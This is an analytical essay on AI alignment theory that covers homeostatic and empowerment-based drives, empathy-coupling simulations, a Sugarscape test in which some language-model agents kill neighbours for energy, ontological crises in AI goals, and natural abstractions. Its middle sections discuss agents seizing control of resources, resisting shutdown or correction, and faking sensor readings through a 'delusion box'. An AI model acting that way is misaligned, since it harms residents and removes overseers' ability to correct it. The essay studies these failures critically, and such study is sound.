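Suppose a robot's battery is at 50 per cent, with a set point of 80, and its processor is at 80°C, with a set point of 40. If one percentage point counts the same as one degree, the gaps are 30 and 40, so the drive is √(30² + 40²) = 50. Cooling the processor to 40°C lowers the drive to 30, a reward of 20. Charging the battery to 80 per cent instead lowers it to 40, a reward of 10. If charging also heats the processor by 10°C, the drive stays at 50 and the reward is zero.

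The same charge would earn a reward of 30 if the processor were already at the right temperature. A large unmet need therefore shrinks the reward for meeting any other need. Keramati and Gutkin remark that one doesn't play chess on an empty stomach. If a partner's hunger were one more variable in the sum, a robot with a large unmet need of its own would earn little reward for feeding the partner.

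Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent that maximises these rewards will minimise its deviations from the set points over time, provided it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the reward lost by moving away from a set point exactly equals the reward gained by returning, so the agent could come close to death and recover without reducing its total reward. The argument for care also requires the agent to look a long way ahead, which it can still do if it discounts later rewards only slightly.

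### Counting options

Step 4 relies on empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. An agent's empowerment in state s is the amount of information that its actions can carry about the state that follows, s′:

$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}$$

The fraction compares how likely s′ is after action a with how likely it is on average over all the actions. The maximum is over p(a), the frequencies with which the agent might choose its actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that if every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures. A robot that can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If a broken wheel limits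 it to two rooms, it has 1 bit, and with a flat battery it has none.

Empowerment counts the distinct outcomes an agent's actions can produce. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because its actions have only two distinct effects. In a terminal state, such as death, empowerment is zero because all actions lead to the same result. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid dying without a separate instruction to survive.

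It is much less clear that the agent will be good to its neighbours. Suppose the valley's AI can open or close one sluice gate, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. A resident with access to the hand wheel unpredictably reverses one command in ten, which cuts the AI's empowerment to about 0.53 bits. If he reversed half the commands, its empowerment would fall to zero. The AI could restore the full bit by locking him out.

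If the resident has a second gate and always sets it as the AI asks, the AI can bring about four combinations, so it has 2 bits. It would also have 2 bits if it took control of the second gate by running a cable to it. The formula gives cooperation and seizure the same score, but it scores seizure higher if the resident sometimes forgets a request.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that one agent's empowerment can limit another's. They reply that where some losses are permanent, taking options from others often backfires because it makes everyone more vulnerable, including the agent taking them. That may be true in many environments, but it depends on the environment and doesn't follow from the definition of empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition doesn't even extend directly to several interacting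 agents.

Even an AI that protected people's empowerment might serve them badly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give her wide influence over things she doesn't care about, even when another arrangement would let her achieve every goal she might have. For example, it might give a resident twenty switches that each change the colour of a lamp (20 bits of empowerment) rather than one working tap (1 bit).

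### Agents that could feed each other

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether agents with homeostatic drives would help one another. Its simplest simulation was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Each of two agents has high or low energy, and an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step. One agent, the holder, has the food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. The episode ends early if either agent stays at low energy for ten steps in a row.

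Yoshida and Man trained the holder under four conditions. In the plainest, it regulated only its own energy. Under "cognitive empathy" it could also observe the partner's energy. Under "affective empathy" it couldn't observe the partner, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own:

$$D=D_{\text{holder}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The remaining condition combined observation with this coupling. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times. Without the coupling, holders rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner, and the episodes stayed short. Holders with the coupling kept both agents going for long periods. Those that couldn't observe the partner passed food very often, while those that could were better at passing it when the partner needed it.

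A short calculation explains the result. In this simulation the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the holder has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food gives the holder a 10 per cent risk of becoming low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. With a coupling weight of 0.5, relieving the partner counts for about 1.47, five times as much. If the weight is zero, relieving the partner counts for nothing, even if the holder can clearly see that it is starving.

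In a harder version, the holder had to fetch the food and carry it along a row of five positions. In one set of tests, it also had to infer the partner's energy from an "expression", a list of five numbers. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the holder could learn to read the partner's from its own. Holders that learned to do this but had no coupling kept the pair alive for 342 steps on average, compared with 2,812 for holders that had both and 1,182 for coupled holders that hadn't learned to read expressions. Better perception made a motivated holder's help more effective but didn't create the motive. The method also relies on the two bodies being alike, and an AI that runs in a data centre couldn't learn much about a person's fever from its own cooling system.

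Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this study as the evidence most relevant to their account of care. It shows that coupling leads agents to help, but Yoshida and Man wrote the coupling into the drive. Agents that had only their own vulnerability and a view of their partner didn't develop the coupling. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, concludes that prosocial behaviour needs some motivation "beyond each individual's homeostasis". In the expected utility formula, the coupling changes U. A programmer could make the same change to an AI without a body, by giving the valley's AI a utility function that falls when residents become ill.

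The study isn't a full test of the argument, though. In its third simulation, both agents could move around a field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Although this is a form of mutual dependence, the agents still didn't help each other without coupling. But each agent had only a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident at each step, and the agents discounted the future by 1 per cent per step. By my arithmetic, the discounted chance of needing rescue was only about 5 per cent.

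A more far-sighted agent, or one in a more dangerous field, might have learned to keep its rescuer alive.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe a study that comes closer to step 6, in which an agent sought as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. When those states included a pet's, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move about more, although its objective didn't mention the pet's welfare. The result depended on the agent representing the pet's states, and the agent's reason to keep the pet moving wasn't necessarily a reason to keep it well.

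### Language models with energy to lose

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of artificial societies. Each model controlled an agent on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving cost 2 units of energy, staying still cost 1, and a food source supplied 50. The prompt stated that agents without energy die, and that an agent could share its energy or kill a neighbour and take theirs, but it included no instruction to survive.

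In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test after adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials with each result.

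| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in a "game" | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

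When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models survival instincts, but the results don't fit a single instinct very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials, yet went for the treasure every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, yet usually refused to cross the poison. The samples also seem tiny, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which would fit six trials per test. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

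All the agents had the same simulated body, the same energy and the same way to die, but some models attacked, some shared and some did neither. Their shared vulnerability didn't determine how they treated a neighbour, so the differences must come largely from how developers had trained them.

A defender of the embodiment argument could reply that a line of text about energy isn't a vulnerable body. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets out what an artificial system would need in order to have stakes of its own. Some internal variable, such as battery charge or sensor damage, must matter to its continued functioning. The system must monitor that variable over time, and changes in it must reorganise what the system attends to and does. Zare points out that a model can ignore a sentence saying its battery is low, but not an actual empty battery. The Sugarscape agents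 only partly met these conditions. The simulation removed them when their energy ran out, but until then falling energy changed only the model's prompt.

Zare doesn't expect real stakes to make a system safe. Stakes would give it something to lose, but they "do not guarantee human-compatible values", and a self-preserving system can be dangerous.

### Partners, prey and patients

Being vulnerable does not always make an animal care about other vulnerable animals. A pike is vulnerable and mortal, and it eats other fish that are too. Wolves depend on both their pack and elk, but they protect the pack and kill the elk. Dependence gives an animal a reason to keep something available, which may mean defending it or eating it.

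A mortal body and a good understanding of other people don't always make a human being care about others. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued that AI must be artificially vulnerable and fully empathic to prevent "sociopathic robots", but human sociopaths already have vulnerable bodies. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes them as feeling little or no concern for other people's pain while still fearing repercussions for themselves.

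An agent that regards others as part of itself has no need to calculate what they are good for, but this kind of self-expansion favours partners who are reliable and easy to coordinate with. Christov-Moore and colleagues open their paper with eldercare as a use for caring machines. A man with dementia who hides his pills and wanders out at night is neither predictable nor well coordinated with his carer, so a robot carer would have less reason to regard him as part of itself than a reliable machine such as the building's lift.

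Interdependence can also end. At first, the valley's AI may need residents to clear branches from the intake screens. Once it has machines for the job, it loses that reason to protect the residents. The best reply Christov-Moore and colleagues could give is that an agent in an unpredictable world never knows whose help it will need, so it would be rash to disable anyone permanently. This gives an AI some reason for restraint, but the reason weakens as the AI becomes better at coping alone. The argument also leaves open how much people would still be worth to the AI.

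### A drive to persist

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but they argue that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world with no stake in it may be more dangerous. They add that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share priorities with people. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to become wary of drastic actions in general.

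The homeostatic model supports part of this. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the gap, so one gap of 20 counts for 400, while two separate gaps of 10 count for 200 in total. An agent with that drive will accept frequent small losses to avoid a rare large one. But it learns to avoid only its own losses. Flooding the town would be irreversible for the residents but might leave all the AI's options open. Shutdown would reduce the AI's empowerment to zero, so the same caution gives it a strong reason to resist being shut down.

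Operators could make shutdown less threatening by promising to restart the AI and keeping that promise. An AI that trusted them might treat shutdown as a kind of sleep. But under Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition, an agent that an outside reset can bring back isn't mortal. Making shutdown safer for the AI therefore reduces the vulnerability that was supposed to make it care about people.

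Shared priorities don't guarantee cooperation either. In the Sugarscape trials, both agents needed energy, which is why some attacked. In a drought, an AI whose pumps and computers need electricity from the dam would share the town's interest in the reservoir but compete with the town for the water.

The comparison with an agent that has no stake in the world is harder to judge. By Bostrom's argument, a bodiless AI could also resist shutdown in order to achieve its goal. But if its only goal is to do what its operators ask, it has no such reason to resist once they cancel the job, whereas a drive to persist would remain. The effect also depends on how that drive is designed. Zare lists "loss of control authority" among the variables that could give a machine stakes of its own, and an AI built that way would register an operator taking back control of the sluice gate as an injury.

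## What happens to a goal when the AI's model of the world changes

Each goal described so far refers to something in a world model, such as a battery's charge, a partner's energy or the level of a reservoir. New information can change an AI's predictions without changing its goal, but only while the AI keeps describing the world in the same terms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions a pizza drone with a mislabelled map. If someone corrects the labels, the drone predicts better and still has the same goal, which is an address. But if someone replaces the map with a list of atoms' positions, the drone has no address to fly to until it can tell which atoms make up the customer's house.

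When an AI's model of the world changes, its original goal may not be well defined in the new ontology, and the AI can't plan until it is. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all.

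Programmers could avoid the problem by never letting the agent's ontology change, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. Programmers can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology they understand, and they may not understand one the agent has learned from experience.

### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old utility function. He works with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a single matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

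The translation φ turns each new state, s, into a probability distribution over the old states, o. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{o}\varphi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

Many translations are possible, so de Blanc looks for the one that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible. He adds a map ψ in the other direction, from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that minimises

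$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. The expression ψT₀φ translates a new state into old terms, lets the old model predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The terms with T therefore test whether each model can stand in for the other, and the terms with A test whether they predict the same observations. (The terms with A follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula don't match.)

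In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
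|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the two corridors match, and the new middle location corresponds about equally to the two old middle ones. Only old location 4 had a utility of 1, so the bottom row of the table gives the new utilities. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

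The same table gives a worse answer for a different goal. Suppose the programmers had wanted the agent at old location 3 because they knew of a charging point two steps from the left end. The agent's new utilities would then be the row for old location 3, so it would go to new location 4, one step past the charger. Old location 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no location in a longer corridor is both. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the programmers' reason for choosing the location can't affect it.

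De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) summarizes his idea as requiring that small changes in ontology produce nearly matching utility functions, and adds that much work remains to determine which changes to a model do not affect its answers.

### Clean water, translated twice

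Even in a small model, the choice of translation can change the agent's plan. Suppose the valley's AI at first classifies the town's water as either clean, with a utility of 1, or contaminated, with a utility of 0, using a test that detects only large amounts of lead. Its improved model distinguishes between no lead, a trace of lead and a lot of lead. A trace could count as clean or as contaminated.

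The AI has two plans. If it keeps the present source, the water will certainly contain a trace of lead. If it switches to a new source, there is a 70 per cent chance of no lead and a 30 per cent chance of a lot.

| Translation | No lead | Trace | A lot | Expected utility of keeping | Expected utility of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water that passes the old test is clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
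| Water with any lead is contaminated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Both translations are reasonable, because water with a trace of lead passes the test the old model relied on, but programmers who asked for clean water presumably didn't want lead in it. De Blanc's measure would count the test result in favour of calling the water clean. If the water picked up much more lead whenever it stood in the pipes, the measure would count that against calling it clean, because clean water in the old model stayed clean. The measure would not take into account the harm that a trace of lead does to a child, because both models contain only states of the water.

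*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests using people's preferences about how to extend their own values, such as a liking for consistency, simplicity or analogy. Where several extensions remain possible, it recommends a conservative mix. Few people would call an equal mix conservative in this case, though. It would give a trace of lead a utility of 0.5, so the AI would switch sources and accept a 30 per cent chance of heavy contamination.

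*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle about a program that learns the right translation from a narrow set of objective questions and answers. If the right translation depends on human values, the program needs information about those values, but the questions were chosen to leave it out.

### Diamonds, nuclei and isotopes

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an AI with unlimited computing power whose task is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. This should be an easier goal than clean water, because the amount of diamond can be defined exactly as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how to find them in the AI's world model.

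Programmers can't find the atoms in AIXI's model of the world. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in its actions and outputs predicted observations and rewards. The programmers know what the predictions mean, because these have to match, say, the signal from a webcam, but they don't know what the rest of the program represents. One program might contain a complete map of atoms in an unknown format. Another might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out the webcam's next signal. To count diamonds using the second program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and extract a concept of diamond from its thoughts. No general rule does this for every program, so the programmers can't tie "diamond" to anything in the hypotheses.

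Arbital considers a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. Each atom in a hypothesis has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. This works until the AI studies nuclei. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so its best explanation of the experiments is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls the AI's webcam input. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, with unpredictable effects on the real universe.

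An agent that believed in nuclei would behave in the same way if its utility function recognised only carbon atoms without parts. Let p be the probability it gives to universes that contain such atoms, and let c be the fixed utility of all other universes:

$$\mathrm{EU}(a)=(1-p)\,c+p\,\mathrm{E}[U\mid a,\ \text{atoms have no parts}]$$

The term with c is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on the other term, even if p is one in a billion. The agent is therefore indifferent to what happens in the kind of world it almost certainly lives in.

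After learning nuclear physics, a person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a general formula for it. Isotopes make it harder. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Before chemists knew about isotopes, they could identify carbon by its atomic weight of about 12 or by the way it bonds. Carbon-14 bonds like carbon but weighs about 14, and the old definition doesn't settle which property matters. Arbital compares deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even an AI that accepts carbon-14 as carbon might avoid it if it counts future diamonds, because carbon-14 is radioactive and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

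A practical AI would represent an aircraft's wings when it worked on aerodynamics and atoms when it worked on chemistry, rather than model the whole world atom by atom. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it made any discovery in physics, so the problem of carrying a goal over to a new model could arise quite early.

Arbital's proposed solutions mostly limit the form of the AI's hypotheses, so that programmers know how to search them. If every hypothesis were a network of causes, for example, a program could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could also look for things bonded to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. The AI could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would have to identify the programmers in its new model too.

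A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that the diamond example creates the problem it is supposed to illustrate, because people are tempted to write a model by hand and point to the diamonds in it. An AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could recognise one the same way after its model of physics changed. The commenter says Bostrom independently made a similar objection. The objection fits language models well, since they learn about diamonds from people who already know about isotopes. But knowing what a diamond is doesn't make an AI value diamonds, and the commenter agrees that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the real world rather than its own perceptions.

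### The reading and the reservoir

According to de Blanc, a goal about sense data avoids the crisis because the possible readings stay the same however the AI explains them. Programmers could tell the valley's AI to keep the float's reading between two marks, and no discovery about water would affect that goal. AIXI uses this approach, but de Blanc rejects it because people want an AI to change the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that change.

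In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied what can go wrong by putting a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. The box takes in the real observation and passes on whatever the agent has programmed it to. They asked which of four ideal agents would use it.

An agent that seeks reward will set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Programming the box is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent expects a perfect reward should there be no box. The agent will therefore cheat, at the latest, when

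$$P>P\bar r+(1-P)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one.

An agent whose goal is a certain sequence of observations will cheat too. Ring and Orseau halve the value of success with each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and faking the sequence with the box takes three, the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. An agent that seeks correct predictions will program the box to show something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

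Cheating doesn't necessarily make an agent passive. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In a simple case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, since only losing that code can still reduce its reward. The reward-seeking agent resembles the self-preserving machines that Christov-Moore and colleagues want to build, but the outside world matters to it only because something there might alter its program.

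The valley's AI could build a delusion box by tying the float in place. This would easily achieve its goal in full if the goal is the reading. But if its goal is the actual level of the reservoir, tying the float is a bad plan, because its world model predicts that the dam may overflow while the reading stays perfect. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends goals that an agent evaluates with its world model, but warns that the model must be accurate. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

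Programmers therefore have to choose between a goal that the AI can satisfy with false readings and one that a change in its model can disrupt. Even sense data may need interpretation. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* argues that AIXI's sharp division between agent and environment is not a well-defined property of the physical universe. Once the valley's AI has a model of its own hardware, "the reading" could refer to the position of the float, the current in a wire or a number in memory.

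### Tegmark's physics challenge

Suppose programmers choose a goal about the world, and the AI discovers that the things it cares about don't exist. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI that is supposed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance, until it understands the human brain completely and concludes that there are no souls. Tegmark, a physicist, thinks that other goals based on our present understanding, such as making human life more meaningful, could also turn out to be undefined. His broader argument runs:

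1. A goal for the whole future of the universe is truly well defined only if it specifies how all the particles should be arranged.
2. Words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" come from human evolution, and nothing guarantees that they have a rigorous definition in terms of particles.
3. The only goals we could program that are sure to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy.
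4. Human beings are probably not the best arrangement of matter for any such goal.
5. So a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal could pursue it better by eliminating us.

Step 1 is too demanding. A goal only has to rank the plans an AI is choosing between, and it can often do this even if some cases are borderline. For example, the water in a reservoir has no exact surface at the scale of molecules, but anyone can tell a full reservoir from an empty one. Tegmark points out that most possible arrangements of particles contain no stars, planets or people, and asks who could say how good those arrangements are. His worry is stronger for an AI that can rearrange matter on a vast scale, since its plans could include many cases that nobody has considered.

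Tegmark's own examples count against step 5. He thinks the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or E. coli, can probably be defined in terms of particles. An AI that maximised the human fraction would be dangerous, but it wouldn't eliminate humanity. If we can define a human being in terms of particles, we may also be able to define a healthy one. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined Tegmark's argument alongside three other criticisms of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive", though he thought they justified some caution about predictions based on the theses.

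The example of souls also combines two problems. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontological crises vary considerably in difficulty. A goal about heat is fairly easy to translate because a known law connects heat to the motion of molecules. A goal about pain is harder because very different physical states may produce pain. A "warrantless" goal, such as finding one's sister when one has no sister, corresponds to nothing in the new model. Tegmark's example is of this last kind because souls turn out not to exist in it, whereas carbon atoms were only found to have parts.

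A utility function that counts saved souls can remain well defined if souls don't exist, because it can give every plan a score of zero. The AI might then act on the small probability it still gave to souls existing, just as the diamond maker acts on the chance that atoms have no parts. It could keep filling churches for centuries while almost certain that this saved no souls.

Tegmark also suggests that an AI might abandon its goal if it came to understand where the goal came from. People who know that evolution selected them for passing on their genes still use contraception, but most of them never had the spread of their genes as a goal. They wanted sex, company and perhaps children, and many still want these after learning about evolution. Contraception therefore shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, which is a real concern for AI training,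 but not that an agent will abandon a goal when it learns the goal's origin.

### How people keep their goals

People have kept most of what they cared about through large changes in their picture of the world. As a comment on *Ontological crisis in humans* puts it, learning that apples consist of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point about physics in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), where he uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal. Physicists who gave up the ether, a medium once thought to carry light, didn't have to give up all earlier physics.

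*Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house, using a world model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function is defined in terms of coins, which the new model doesn't represent. A person who learns particle physics keeps the everyday model, along with the goals that depend on it, and uses the physics where it helps. People have never had to decide exactly which movements of particles constitute pain, so their experience of learning physics isn't evidence that they could translate their values into a completely new model.

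The comparison with people therefore assumes that an AI would keep its old concepts alongside its new ones. This is plausible for an AI that describes the world at several levels of detail, and language models have learned many everyday concepts. It is less plausible for an AI that drops a concept as soon as it finds a better way to make predictions.

The comparison also assumes that future changes will be about as easy to absorb as past ones. A reference page on the discussion site LessWrong gives loss of faith in God as a clear human case of an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith but continues to help the poor for a different reason. *Ontological crisis in humans* questions whether losing faith is a severe crisis, since the believer stops believing in gods but still believes in people and matter. *Ontological Crises* (2018) similarly objects that writers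 usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

If minds could be copied, a town that gives each resident one vote would have to reconsider its rule, because one resident could make a thousand copies of herself. An AI could face a similar question about what counts as itself. Kulveit (2025), in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, argues that AIs don't need the narrow human idea of the self as a single instance, but may acquire it because people shape AI in their own image. An AI that acquired this idea along with a goal of self-preservation might defend one running process. If it then came to think of its weights as itself, it could let the process end.

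A crash like the robot's is one of the safer outcomes. In Armstrong's classification, which Pärnpuu reproduces, an AI that can't make sense of the world at all poses no danger. An AI with a scrambled utility function that it can still act on poses a very high danger, though people may be able to detect the change. Armstrong gives his highest rating, "maximal", to a utility function with a lot of noise added, because the change is difficult to detect.

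### Agents that revise their own models

In 2016, Pärnpuu wrote that ontology identification was not yet a practical problem because programmers still controlled how their systems represented the world. Some newer agents build and revise these representations themselves while they act. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent is given its available actions but not their effects. It infers the game's objects, types and relations, and writes one program to predict the effects of its actions and another to predict reward. It also keeps a list of candidate goals, so its idea of the goal is a guess that it can revise along with its ontology.

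A wrong guess does limited harm in a game because the real scoring rule stays fixed and the agent can check its guess against it. *OntoAct* (2026) also used a fixed scoring rule when it tested agents in seven game worlds with altered rules, scoring them on achievements and changes in health. The OntoAct agent had the highest average score, though worlds that combined several changes remained difficult. A competing agent called NeSyC sometimes learned conditions so restrictive that it couldn't form a plan and repeatedly waited. The fault was in its beliefs about what its actions required, though an observer might have thought it had lost its goal.

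Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour determines a model of how its actions change the environment. The proof uses goals that work like bets, such as whether an action will lead to a certain state at most k times in n attempts. The agent's choices between these bets reveal the probabilities it acts on. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of possible states, so it doesn't cover what happens to a goal when the agent replaces those states with others.

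Goals can also change ontologies. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. Her immediate goal becomes fixing the bicycle, and she starts to think of it differently because different properties now matter. Likewise, an AI that has spent years keeping a reservoir's water level between two marks may have had no reason to distinguish a hospital from a car wash.

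## Whether an AI's concepts would match ours, including the concept of a person

An AI that has never needed to tell a hospital from a car wash might learn the difference as soon as it mattered, but it might also divide up a town's buildings in a way no person would think of. If most learning systems end up with roughly the same concepts, programmers can hope to find something close to "person" in an AI's world model, and to find it again after the model changes, but the model may contain no such concept if each system forms its own.

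### Summaries that matter at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made the best-known case for shared concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he sets it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, consists of three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that is relevant far away from it.
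2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle. When balls bounce around in a closed box, even a slight uncertainty about their positions soon grows until nobody can predict where any ball is. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use these to make predictions.

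In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is going, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise soon swamps any effect a hair could have on the mouse. An animal with quite different aims would have the same reason to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs.

People care about trees, cars and each other, and few could describe what they want in terms of particles. Wentworth hopes that, if the hypothesis is true, the concepts people care about can be specified precisely and an AI will already have learned them.

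### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that an agent can't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions under which one agent's latent is sure to have a counterpart in another agent's model. For a latent Λ and two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon,\;\; H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

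The equation on the left is the mediation condition. Once an agent knows Λ, neither set of observations gives it any more information about the other. The inequalities on the right are the redundancy condition. H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits, so each set of observations must almost determine Λ by itself. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Suppose a sensor reports whether the valley's sluice gate is open or shut, and each reading has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The AI takes eighteen readings and divides them into two batches of nine. Given the gate's real position, the errors in one batch are independent of the errors in the other, so the position satisfies mediation exactly. If open and shut were equally likely beforehand, a single reading would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the position, but a batch of nine leaves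 only about 0.005, so the position very nearly satisfies redundancy too. The number of wrong readings in the first batch doesn't satisfy redundancy, because the AI can't work it out from the second batch.

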